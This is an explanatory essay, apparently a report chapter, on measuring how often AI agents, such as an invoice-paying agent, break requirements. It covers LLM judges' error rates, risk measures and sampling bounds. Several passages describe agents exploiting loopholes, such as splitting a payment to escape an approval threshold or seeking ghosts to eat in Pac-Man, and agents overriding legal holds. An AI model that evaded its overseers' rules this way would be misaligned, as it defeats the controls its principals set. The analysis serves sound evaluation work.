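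Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (University of Luxembourg, 2026), uses the term "norm avoidance" for formally following a norm while using a loophole to defeat its purpose. It gives the example of people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners could go outside. It also describes a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when next to an orange one. Eating ghosts still earns points, so an agent trained to maximise its score has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

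Using an exception is not always avoidance. Someone who owned a dog before the lockdown did nothing wrong by walking it. Alcaraz therefore asks whether the agent was responsible for suspending the norm. It was responsible if, when it acted, another available action would have made the suspension less likely. Even then, he excuses the agent if it suspended the norm while pursuing another legitimate goal that it could not have reached otherwise. If outside events suspended the norm, the agent should still comply when it can reach its goal that way. The late electricity payment counts against the invoice agent under this test, because asking for approval on the day the bill arrived would have made the emergency less likely.

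The test is hard to apply to the agents that companies now use. Alcaraz computes responsibility from numerical estimates that his agents learn in small simulated worlds, and nobody has such estimates for a language model with a mailbox and a payment tool. His examples also don't show how often language-model agents avoid norms. As a cruder substitute, an assessor can accept the emergency exception only if the agent requested approval within a day of receiving the bill.

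A threshold can create a loophole even if the rule has no exceptions. If the agent pays an invoice of 14,200 euros in two instalments of 7,100, neither payment exceeds 10,000 euros, so the approval requirement never applies. The company can fix this by applying the threshold to the total paid on each invoice. But it has to notice the problem first, and it can't do so from the measured violation rate, because the split payments aren't counted as violations.

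### Norms that conflict

Suppose the company adds a requirement to pay every undisputed invoice by its due date. An invoice for 12,000 euros is due today, and the only manager who can approve it is ill. The agent must either miss the due date or pay without approval. If every test trajectory contained a conflict like this, every agent would have a violation probability of 100 per cent, however careful it was.

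Kasenberg and Scheutz met the same difficulty when planning a robot's behaviour. If the robot can't obey all its norms, its best chance of full obedience is zero, and this number can't help it choose between bad options. Their solution is to let the robot suspend a norm at a cost:

Violation cost = Σ γᵗ × w(t)

Here w(t) is the total weight of the norms that the robot suspends at step t. The discount factor γ, set to 0.99, makes later violations count slightly less. The weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting a conversation, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 for preventing injury to humans.

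In one scenario, broken glass is on the floor, and the chance that the human walks into that room is 0.125 per step. Leaving the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it damages the robot and carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums. In another scenario, the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone. Warning the human and never cleaning the glass carries a penalty of about 104, so the robot gives the warning even if it interrupts a call.

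The method has been shown to work only in a simulation with two rooms and four norms. Someone has to set the weights, and the method requires full knowledge of how each action changes the world. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves question whether a future violation should count for less than a present one.

An assessor of the invoice agent could more simply write the priority into the weaker rule: pay every undisputed invoice by its due date unless a required approval is missing. The agent would then comply with both rules while it waits for the manager's approval. Test cases can help find such conflicts. If even a careful human clerk cannot complete a case without violating a rule, the fault is probably in the requirements.

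### Does meeting the requirements make an agent safe?

Suppose the company has resolved every conflict and closed every loophole it knows about, and its agent complies perfectly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that this would not make the system safe. Requirements express what the people behind a system want from it, while safety concerns harm to others, which the system can cause even when it does exactly what those people want. If the company's policy is to reject all disputes under 100 euros with a standard letter, an agent can send every letter on time and still deprive small suppliers of money they are owed. Khlaaf thinks that equating safety with meeting the system's intent has allowed developers to "abdicate safety".

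The best reply is to derive the requirements from an analysis of hazards. This is compatible with Khlaaf's account, which distinguishes ordinary system requirements from safety requirements, which engineers derive from a risk assessment. The company would list the harms that the agent could cause, work out what conduct leads to each, and forbid that conduct. For example, to prevent payments to impostors, it might require that when a payee's bank account has changed since the last payment, the agent never pays into the new account until a person has confirmed the change by telephone. The rate at which an agent breaks this rule is evidence about a real danger.

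But the analysis can only produce requirements for hazards that somebody thought of. Khlaaf argues that a general model has too many applications for anyone to tractably assess its risks without first describing the specific conditions under which it is supposed to work, an idea she borrows from automated driving. A company can describe those conditions for an invoice agent, but doing so for a general assistant is about as hard as stating a narrow intended purpose, which Faroldi says nobody can do. So the reply works best for the agents to which the intended-use method already applies.

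The check does not show how much harm remains when an agent keeps every requirement, or whether the tests exercise every requirement on the list. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) reports a pilot study that generated test scenarios from structured descriptions of four regulated industries. These scenarios covered 48.3 per cent of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1 per cent for scenarios built around invented user personas. An agent could pass all of these tests without facing a situation where the remaining requirements apply.

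Khlaaf also objects to measuring software safety by failure rates at all. Hardware parts wear out at random, but software fails because of flaws in its design, which counting failures does not reveal. The missing check in Microsoft's banking agent was such a flaw, and the measured violation rate would have depended partly on how many loan requests the test set happened to contain. The objection is weaker for agents built on language models. Their behavior varies from run to run, so a failure rate has a clear meaning for a stated mix of tasks. But an agent with a low overall rate can still fail nearly every time on one type of task.

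### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even with good requirements, an assessor observes only the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong. The judge's sensitivity is the share of violating trajectories it flags, and its specificity is the share of compliant trajectories it passes.

Let p be the true violation rate and q the share of all trajectories that the judge flags. Some of the flags are correct, and the others fall on compliant trajectories:

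q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 2 per cent of trajectories, the true violation rate is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.1 per cent. Nearly half the flags are false alarms, even though the judge wrongly flags only one compliant trajectory in a hundred.

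When violations are rarer, most flags are false alarms. Suppose the agent violates a requirement in 100 of 100,000 trajectories, or 0.1 per cent. The judge flags 90 of those 100, along with 999 of the 99,900 compliant trajectories. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, about 8 per cent, are correct.

The correction is only as accurate as the estates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the judge flags 2 per cent of trajectories, the true rate is about 1.7 per cent if its specificity is 0.995, but about 0.6 per cent if its specificity is 0.985. An uncertainty of half a percentage point either side of 0.99 therefore makes a threefold difference to the result. If the judge flags fewer trajectories than its estimated false-alarm rate alone would produce, the formula gives a negative number. In that case, either the specificity estimate is too low or the true rate is so small that chance variation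 hides it.

Adding requirements makes false alarms more common. A trajectory counts as compliant only if the judge passes it on every requirement. If there are 15 requirements, and the judge has a specificity of 0.99 on each with independent errors, a trajectory that violates none of them has an 86 per cent chance of passing them all.

### How well do language models judge trajectories?

Wang and colleagues tested language models as judges on 400 risky and 136 safe synthetic trajectories, averaging about 24 steps. Each model had to decide whether the agent had done anything unsafe. They published accuracy and F1 scores, which imply the following sensitivities and specificities:

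| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained human evaluators (average of three) | 94% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 88% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B, a specialised safety model | 96% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B, a specialised safety model | under 1% | 100% |

The specialised models are nearly useless here. One flagged almost everything and the other almost nothing, although they ran with their standard prompts and might do better after adaptation. The general models in the table were much better, but none comes close to the 99 per cent specificity in the worked example. Two other general models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, reached about 99 per cent but flagged only about 33 and 26 per cent of the risky trajectories. If 1 per cent of 10,000 trajectories contained a violation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag about 2,490 trajectories,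 of which about 88 would contain one. The correction formula could not make the estimate reliable, because with only 136 safe trajectories to test on, the judge's specificity is uncertain by several percentage points, which is more than the 1 per cent that the assessor wants to measure.

These models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may be better judges. Letting the same models reason more did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 detected risky trajectories best with extended reasoning switched off.

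Narrower questions may help more. In Risky-Bench, a model judge decided whether the agent had broken the specific rule it was given for each task. Zheng and colleagues report that two people checked each verdict and corrected fewer than 5 per cent. A second model judge disagreed with the first on 3.4 per cent. The paper doesn't report sensitivity and specificity separately, and two models may agree because they overlook the same things. People who see a verdict before checking it may also be inclined to accept it. Still, the contrast with HINTBench suggests that a company should ask its judge "Did this email contain supplier data?" rather than "Was this run safe?"

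Judges are worse at identifying what went wrong. When Wang and colleagues asked for the risky steps and which of the five constraints each one violated, the best model had an F1 score of 46 out of 100, and the human evaluators scored 82. F1 combines the share of real problems found with the share of reported problems that are real. Violation probabilities for individual requirements will therefore be less reliable than the overall rate, unless a company judges each requirement separately.

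Judges also do worse on unfinished runs. GPT-5.5's sensitivity fell to 45 per cent on trajectories cut off just after the first risky action. So a judge that reads the complete record afterwards has an advantage over a monitor that must decide while the agent is working.

The company can avoid much of this trouble by using a model judge only where necessary. Microsoft recommends using a fixed rule when a recorded field is enough to decide whether a requirement was met, and a model otherwise. For the invoice agent, only the data requirement needs a model.

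People can then reread what the model flags, but they make mistakes too. If a reader as accurate as the HINTBench evaluators checked the 1,089 flags from the earlier example, and the reader's errors were unrelated to the model's, about 110 false alarms would remain alongside 85 real violations. The company would need several readers, or a discussion of each doubtful case. Rereading flags also would not catch the ten violations that the model missed. Those are among the 98,911 unflagged trajectories, so a reader would have to go through nearly 10,000 trajectories, on average, for each violation found.

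## How is the violation probability defined, and what does it leave out?

Even a perfect judge can only sort trajectories by whether they break a requirement. To get a probability, the company also needs to know how likely each trajectory is. Faroldi describes the measure only in words, but a formula follows from ordinary probability theory.

### From a policy and an environment to one number

At each step of a run, the agent has a history h, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy π gives the probability of each next action, given that history. In an agent built on a language model, the policy comes from the model, its instructions, its sampling settings and any memory it keeps. The environment E gives the probability of each next observation, such as a manager's reply or an error from the bank. It also supplies the tasks, so it includes the mix of invoices.

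Multiplying these probabilities along a run gives the probability of that exact trajectory, up to a horizon of H steps:

P(trajectory) = E(o₁) × Π π(aₜ | hₜ) × E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here o₁ is the opening task, aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ₊₁ is the observation that follows it, and the product Π runs over all the steps.

Each requirement marks out a set of bad trajectories. For the invoice agent, these are the trajectories with a late answer, those with an unapproved payment and those with a leak. The violation probability V is the probability of the union of these sets, which contains every trajectory that belongs to at least one of them:

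V(π, E, H) = P(late ∪ unapproved ∪ leak)

Take a single invoice for 14,200 euros and only the approval requirement. Suppose the agent asks the manager for approval 95 per cent of the time and otherwise pays at once. The manager approves in time in 90 per cent of cases and otherwise doesn't reply. When no reply comes, the agent keeps waiting 80 per cent of the time and pays anyway 20 per cent of the time. Four trajectories are possible:

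| Trajectory | Probability | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, gets approval, pays | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | No |
| Asks, gets no reply, waits | 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.076 | No |
| Asks, gets no reply, pays anyway | 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.019 | Yes |
| Pays without asking | 0.05 | Yes |

The violation probability is 0.019 + 0.05, or 6.9 per cent. If the developers change the policy so that the agent pays without asking only 1 per cent of the time, it falls to 3.0 per cent. If the agent stays the same but the manager replies to only half the requests, it rises to 14.5 per cent. If the record stops after the agent's first action, the figure is 5 per cent, because the agent has not yet had time to stop waiting for a reply and pay.

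Lengthening the horizon can never lower the violation probability, because a later step can't undo an earlier violation. Adding a requirement can't lower it either. Two agents' probabilities are therefore comparable only if the assessor used the same requirements and horizon for both.

V has a value only after someone fixes E, so Faroldi limits the measure to constrained settings. For a general assistant, nobody can say which mix of tasks to use.

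The bad sets contain whole trajectories rather than outcomes because an agent can violate a requirement during a run and still produce the right outcome. For example, an invoice agent might pay the right sum to the right supplier after showing that supplier a rival's prices. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding which of an agent's runs to accept, formalizes this point. If the decision depends only on a score for the final answer, limiting the errors visible in that answer does not by itself limit failures earlier in the run.

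### How the horizon changes the number

If every step has the same chance p of a violation, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation, a run of 200 steps has an 18 per cent chance of at least one. The same formula works for tasks, so an agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation per task has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in 1,000 tasks.

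The formula also shows how strict a yearly target is. If the company handles 24,000 invoices a year and wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any violation that year, the agent may violate a requirement in only about one invoice in 2.4 million.

"Violation probability" can also refer to a single answer. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the chance that a model's output for a given input breaks a constraint, and caps it with a "risk budget" for that input. The paper warns that small risks from each query may accumulate when people use a model repeatedly or as part of an agent.

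Gasiola and colleagues explain the ambiguity with a weather forecast. A 40 per cent chance of rain might mean that it rains at some point on 40 per cent of such days, or that each minute has a 40 per cent chance of rain, in which case rain at some point in the day is almost certain. Similarly, a system can look low-risk when harm is measured per interaction but not when it is measured per year, because the chances accumulate over users and time.

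A rate per step is the easiest of these to manipulate. Suppose a developer rewrites an agent so that it takes 400 smaller steps to do a job that used to take 200, and it still violates a requirement in 18 per cent of jobs. Its violation rate per step has halved, although the agent is no safer. A rate per completed task or per year does not have this flaw.

### When steps depend on one another

Real steps are rarely independent, and the average rate per step is a poor guide to the risk over a whole run unless one knows how the violations cluster. In the earlier example, a run has 200 steps with an average violation rate of 0.1 per cent each. If the agent misunderstands a rule in one run out of 1,000 and then breaks it at every step, the chance that a run contains a violation is only 0.1 per cent. If no run ever contains more than one violation, the chance is 20 per cent, the highest possible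 at this average rate. Assuming independence gives 18 per cent, close to that limit.

Earlier steps can make a later violation more likely, even when the agent took them correctly. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, tested 13 small language models that decide whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file. Each model worked through a queue of ten items and was not allowed to act on the seventh, for example because the file was under a legal hold. In half the runs, the third item was a similar file whose hold had been lifted, so the model was right to delete it. In the other half, the third item was ordinary. In the most affected model, the share of runs in which it wrongly acted on the seventh item was 5.5 per cent when the third item was ordinary and 53 per cent when it was the similar file. Testing that model's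 seventh decision without the similar file earlier in the queue would therefore have underestimated the risk about tenfold. The difference was small in some of the other models, and larger models may behave differently.

An exact formula for dependent steps replaces the fixed rate p with a conditional one:

V = 1 − Π (1 − qₜ)

Here qₜ is the chance of a violation at step t among runs that have had none before. Kaptein and colleagues want a monitor to compute a related score before each action. Their score is for one particular history, whereas qₜ is an average over all violation-free histories that reach step t. An assessor can avoid estimating qₜ by judging complete runs, as *ToolChain-CRC* does. It treats each run as a single statistical object, so the steps within a run don't have to be independent.

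Differences between tasks cause a similar error when the same task is repeated. Suppose a supplier resubmits a payment request that the agent should refuse, and the agent wrongly pays 5 per cent of such requests on average. If every request carries the same 5 per cent risk, the supplier has a 40 per cent chance of being paid at least once in ten attempts. If half the requests carry a 10 per cent risk and the rest none, the average chance is 33 per cent. If the agent always pays one request in 20 and never pays the others, the chance stays at 5 per cent, because repetition makes no difference. Tian and colleagues prove that a pooled rate can only overstate the risk here, so they measured repeated requests directly. The pooled rate is correct, however, if each new task is drawn independently from the same mix.

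When the dependence is unknown, one can still calculate an upper limit. The simplest is the sum of the separate probabilities, which gives the 20 per cent above. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) develops a more refined limit for a monitor with uncertain information, such as whether a document is sensitive. Its method searches over the joint distributions compatible with that information and computes a conservative bound on the highest probability of a violation.

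### Three quantities that can rank agents differently

Besides the violation probability, Faroldi's brief refers to a weighted sum of violations and to the gap between optimal and actual performance. Two imaginary invoice agents show how much the choice matters. Their chances of breaking each requirement in a run are:

| Requirement broken | Agent A | Agent B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reply | 2% | 6% | 1 |
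| Unapproved payment | 1% | 0.2% | 10 |
| Data leak | 0.5% | 0.1% | 100 |

A is less likely than B to commit at least one violation. If the three kinds of violation are independent, the probability is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995), or 3.5 per cent, for A and 6.3 per cent for B. A ranks better even without independence, because its probability is at most 3.5 per cent, the sum of its three rates, while B's is at least 6 per cent, its rate of late replies.

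B does better on the weighted sum. With the weights in the table, A's sum is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.62, and B's is 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.18. Faroldi doesn't mention weights for severity, but without them a late reply counts as much as a leak. The calculation doesn't assume independence, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

The result depends on the weights, though. With weights of 1, 2 and 5, A would score 0.065 and B 0.069, so A would look slightly safer. Rabanser and colleagues use an even narrower severity scale, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and they count only the worst violation in each task. If late replies are low, unapproved payments medium and leaks high, A scores 0.015 and B 0.017, so A again looks marginally safer. Anyone who publishes a weighted sum should also publish the separate probabilities.

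The performance gap depends on more than violations:

Gap = average value of a run by the best possible agent − average value of a run by the actual agent

Suppose each unit of weight stands for a loss of 100 euros, so that a late reply costs 100 euros and a leak costs 10,000. Violations then cost A an average of 62 euros per invoice and B 18 euros. Suppose also that A collects every early-payment discount, while B is cautious about payments and misses discounts worth an average of 50 euros per invoice. If the best possible agent breaks no requirement and misses no discount, the gap between it and A is 62 euros per invoice, and the gap between it and B is 68 euros, so A is again better on this measure.

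A company choosing between the agents might well care about those 50 euros, but a regulator probably would not, since lost discounts harm nobody outside the company. Calculating the gap also requires a numerical value for every trajectory. A ranking from best to worst isn't enough, because averaging ranks doesn't give an amount in euros.

### Severity, repetition and rare large losses

Besides severity, the probability of violation leaves out how often a violation recurs within a run and the size of rare, extreme losses.

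The violation probability does not count further violations after the first in a run, and this omission is the easiest to overlook. An agent that leaks one supplier's prices in 0.5 per cent of runs has the same violation probability as one that leaks 40 suppliers' prices equally often. The figure also depends on how a company divides the work into runs. If each run processes a batch of 100 invoices, ten leaks in one batch count as one bad run. The expected number of violations avoids this problem, as does a loss that grows with each violation.

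Expected loss, the sum of each possible loss times its probability, accounts for both severity and repetition. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for continuously monitoring AI systems, defines AI risk as expected loss over a stated time horizon. The size of a loss can depend on the type of harm, the number of people affected and how quickly the effects spread. The proposed software can't directly observe the losses, their probabilities or the resulting risk, so it infers risk ratings for the system's data, hardware and models from the system's behavior.

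An average also hides how the losses are distributed. Agent A's expected loss is 62 euros per invoice. If every invoice were disputed, an agent whose only failure was replying late to 62 per cent of disputes, at 100 euros each, would have the same expected loss. But only A can cost the company 10,000 euros in one run. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a driverless car doesn't crash on average. They also reject considering only the worst possible outcome, because a car that had to avoid every conceivable crash would never leave the garage.

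Two measures lie between these extremes. Value at risk is the loss that at most a chosen share of runs exceed. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over that worst share of runs. For a share α, it is:

CVaR(L) = the minimum over b of { b + E[max(L − b, 0)] / α }

Here L is the loss from a run, b is a trial value for the threshold, and E now means an average.

Suppose no run of agent A contains more than one violation. The worst 1 per cent of its runs then consists of leaks (0.5 per cent of all runs, at 10,000 euros each) and unapproved payments (another 0.5 per cent, at 1,000 euros each). These runs cost 5,500 euros on average, and the formula gives the same result with b = 1,000. For B, the worst 1 per cent contains mostly late replies, and the average is 1,270 euros. For the imaginary agent that only replies late, the average is 100 euros.

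If a leak cost 10 million euros instead of 10,000, A's violation probability would still be 3.5 per cent. Its value at risk for the worst 1 per cent would still be 1,000 euros, because leaks occur in only 0.5 per cent of runs, but its CVaR would rise to about 5 million euros. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example, in which one option costs 1, 2 or 3 and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent in each case. Value at risk for the worst 30 per cent is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so the second is rated less risky.

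They draw the same conclusion about chance constraints, the caps on probability that planners use in robotics. These caps suit events that either happen or don't, such as collisions, but not losses that vary in size. Similarly, a violation probability leaves out little if all violations of a requirement are about equally bad, as with late replies, but a great deal if they range from trivial to ruinous, as with leaks.

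### What a good risk measure should satisfy

Financial mathematicians have tried to settle which risk measures make sense by listing properties that any such measure should have. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four, and Majumdar and Pavone adapt them to robots. They imagine a certification agency that asks a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover possible damage. The risk is the size of the deposit. For agents, the four properties are:

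- Monotonicity: if one agent loses at least as much as another in every possible situation, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: an extra cost of 100 euros that is certain to arise adds 100 euros to the deposit.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two agents together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

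Majumdar and Pavone add two more conditions. If two losses always rise and fall together, the deposit for their combined loss should equal the sum of their separate deposits, because neither agent offsets the other's failures. This could easily apply to two copies of an agent that make the same mistakes. If two agents have the same distribution of losses, their deposits should be equal, even if different situations cause the losses.

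Expected loss and CVaR satisfy all six properties. Value at risk fails subadditivity, and Majumdar and Pavone report that the committee that sets international banking standards replaced it with CVaR in its guidelines in 2014. Violation probability fails positive homogeneity because it doesn't measure severity, so doubling every loss leaves it unchanged.

A provider can also get around a fixed limit on violation probability by splitting work between agents. Suppose a regulator accepts any agent that breaks a requirement in at most 1 per cent of runs. A single agent that does so in 1.2 per cent of runs is rejected. If the provider splits the work between two agents that each independently break a requirement in 0.6 per cent of runs, both are accepted, although the chance that at least one of them breaks a requirement is still about 1.2 per cent. The regulator can prevent this by applying the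 limit to the whole job.

These properties are reasonable for money but may not be for everything an agent can damage. The deposit makes sense only if losses have a price, which is doubtful for some fundamental rights. Majumdar and Pavone themselves question subadditivity for low-level robot control, where a task may consist of parts that the robot can't perform separately.

Measures of rare losses can also lead to inconsistent decisions when an agent learns more over time. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) extended their theory to several periods for reasons of this kind in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*. Suppose a company accepts a plan if the average loss over the worst half of outcomes is at most 10,000 euros. Tomorrow it will learn which of two equally likely situations it is in. In one, it has a 25 per cent chance of losing 20,000 euros and otherwise loses nothing. In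 the other, it is certain to lose 10,000 euros. The worst half averages 10,000 euros in either situation, so the company knows it will accept the plan tomorrow. But calculated today, over both situations, the worst half averages 12,500 euros, so the company rejects the plan.

Majumdar and Pavone avoid such contradictions by applying a risk measure one step at a time, from the end of the run back to the start, but they admit that the result is harder to interpret. A violation probability doesn't produce these contradictions, because today's probability is the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. If all of those are within a limit, today's is too.

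### Ranking the rules instead of weighting them

Weights such as 1, 10 and 100 imply that enough late replies are as bad as a leak. A company that rejects this trade can rank its requirements instead. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, offers a way to do this for systems such as driverless cars. Each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it. Some rules outrank others, some are equal in rank, and some pairs, such as protecting property and protecting animals, may have no ranking at all. Each rule also has its own risk measure ρ, such as an average or a CVaR, and its own tolerance γ. Only risk beyond the tolerance counts:

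Counted risk = max(ρ − γ, 0)

One plan is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher-ranked one.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on a pavement. If it keeps its speed, the chance of a collision is 0.1 per cent. If it slows gently, a collision would be less violent, but some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross, and the chance rises to 1 per cent. With severity measured as the square of the collision speed, keeping speed has an average severity of 0.225 and a worst case of 225, while slowing has an average of 1.75 and a worst case of 175. Keeping speed is therefore better on probability and average severity, but worse on worst-case severity. The car can also avoid a collision by braking hard or moving a metre out of its lane, but both violate lower-ranked rules.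 If the company tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of collision, the car should keep its speed. If it tolerates only a lower chance, the car should brake or swerve, depending on how much deviation from the lane the company tolerates.

The same approach can compare agents A and B. Suppose leaks outrank unapproved payments, which outrank late replies, and the risk measure for each rule is the probability of breaking it. If the company tolerates no leaks, B ranks higher because it leaks less often, regardless of its late replies. If the company tolerates leaks in 0.5 per cent of runs and unapproved payments in 1 per cent, both agents are within the limits, and A ranks higher because it replies late less often.

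A ranking is easier to set than weights because the company only has to decide that a leak is worse than a late reply, not how many times worse. But the tolerances now settle much of the trade-off that the weights settled before. Without them, even a tiny reduction in leaks would justify any number of late replies. The car example is illustrative, and Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best under every risk measure and tolerance.

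### A probability for each class of severity

A simpler way to keep severity in the measure is to sort violations into classes and report a probability for each. Agent A's result would then be 2 per cent for minor violations, 1 per cent for serious ones and 0.5 per cent for grave ones. Readers could apply their own weights, rank the classes, or set a limit for each.

Safety engineers already set very low limits on the probability of the most serious failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4, the strictest level of an international standard for safety systems, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score for agents, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent could still have a good average score.

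Classes can recover much of the information about repetition and extreme losses. The company could define a leak of one supplier's prices as serious and a leak affecting more than ten suppliers as grave, so that repeated violations move a run into a higher class. If each class covers a range of losses, the probabilities also give limits on the expected loss, except that the top class has no upper end. If "grave" means any loss above 5,000 euros, it covers both 6,000 euros and 10 million. An added class for catastrophic losses would have no upper end either.

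The other drawback is that testing provides the least data on the most serious violations, because they are usually the rarest. At agent B's rates, 1,000 test runs would contain an average of 60 late replies but only one leak.

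## How many runs are needed, and how should they be drawn?

How much evidence a test gives depends on the number of runs and on how the assessor draws them. A sound sampling protocol has six steps:

1. Describe the mix of tasks, users and conditions that the agent meets in real use, known as its operational profile.
2. Draw test tasks at random from that profile.
3. Fix the agent's version, instructions, tools and settings.
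4. Run the agent once on each task, in a fresh copy of the environment.
5. Judge every trajectory against the requirements.
6. Compute an upper confidence bound, a value that the procedure places above the true probability in a stated share of cases, such as 95 per cent.

The invoice company can take its profile from last year's 24,000 invoices. A developer without such records has to model the conditions instead. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing them with a probability model and drawing test cases from it. The model shows when testing can stop, but labelling enough cases usually takes a long time, so the paper recommends generating them by simulation.

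Step 3 matters because the result holds only for the configuration the company tested. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) count prompt formats, inference settings and the execution context as part of what an evaluation measures. For agents, they also include the starting state, such as the files and mock services the agent starts with. If the company changes the model or the payment tool, it needs new runs.

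Fresh copies keep one run from influencing the next. But if the agent remembers earlier invoices in real use, wiping its memory between runs would make the test unrealistic. The company should then treat a longer stretch, such as a month of work, as one run, and simulate many months.

### Hard cases and how to weight them

Testers tend to collect hard cases. Suppose they pick 200 invoices from suppliers that have just changed their bank account, and the agent breaks a requirement on 20. The violation rate for those invoices is 10 per cent, but the violation probability in use is lower because most invoices are easier.

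Stratified sampling makes such cases usable. The assessor sorts the work into groups with known shares, draws tasks at random within each group, and weights each group's rate by its share:

| Type of invoice | Share of the work | Runs | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Disputed | 8% | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Changed bank account | 2% | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The estimated violation probability is 0.90 × 0.2% + 0.08 × 2% + 0.02 × 10%, or 0.54%. Dividing 27 violations by 1,000 runs would give 2.7%, five times as much. The tester has to draw invoices at random within each group, because picking the trickiest ones will inflate the estimate of that group's rate.

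For a cautious upper bound, the assessor can bound each group's rate at 98.3 per cent confidence, so that the three chances of error add up to 5 per cent, and then add the bounds, weighted by each group's share of the work. This gives about 1.8 per cent. Routine invoices contribute 1.1 percentage points of that, because they make up most of the work and their rate is still uncertain after 500 runs. The company would therefore lower the bound most by testing more routine invoices.

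The company can also use the known weights to update the estimate without new runs. If changed bank accounts rose to 10 per cent of the work and routine invoices fell by the same amount, the estimate would be 1.3 per cent. But if nobody tests a group that makes up 1 per cent of the work, that group could add as much as one percentage point to the overall probability of a violation.

### What a clean record supports

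Suppose the agent violates a requirement in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n independent runs contain no violations, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no violations would be less than 5 per cent. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 clean runs (299 is the exact minimum), below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995, and below 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000.

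*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same reasoning to audit eight sets of safety tests for language models. The sets are large enough for frequent kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. AdvBench, for example, has 520 harmful prompts, so a result with no failures supports an upper bound of about 0.6 per cent on the failure rate for prompts like those.

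The 95 per cent confidence level means that, among agents whose true violation rate is 1 per cent or more, at most one in 20 would produce 299 clean runs. The probability that an agent with a clean record has a true rate below 1 per cent may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely such a rate was before the test.

### When some runs contain violations

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the bound to any number of violations. Its upper bound is the highest violation rate that would still give a 5 per cent chance of seeing no more violations than were observed. For 12 violations in 1,000 runs, the estimated rate is 1.2 per cent and the upper bound is about 1.9 per cent.

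Each violation increases the number of runs needed to support a given limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies learned by trial and error, calculates the run counts for a limit of 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. The same method gives the counts for a stricter test:

| Violations observed | Runs for "below 5%" at 90% confidence | Runs for "below 1%" at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
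| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |
| 3 | 132 | 773 |

The smallest test, 299 runs with no violations allowed, is often a bad choice because it fails many good agents. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* therefore recommends setting limits in advance on both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of failing a good one. With about 1,940 runs and up to 12 violations allowed, the same agent would pass about 82 per cent of the time, while an agent at the 1 per cent limit would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time.

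Some testing software already uses such bounds to reach its verdicts. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agent workflows after a change, uses the Clopper-Pearson interval to prove a limit on how often an agent below the required pass rate will receive a "pass". In practice, it computes a similar but approximate interval.

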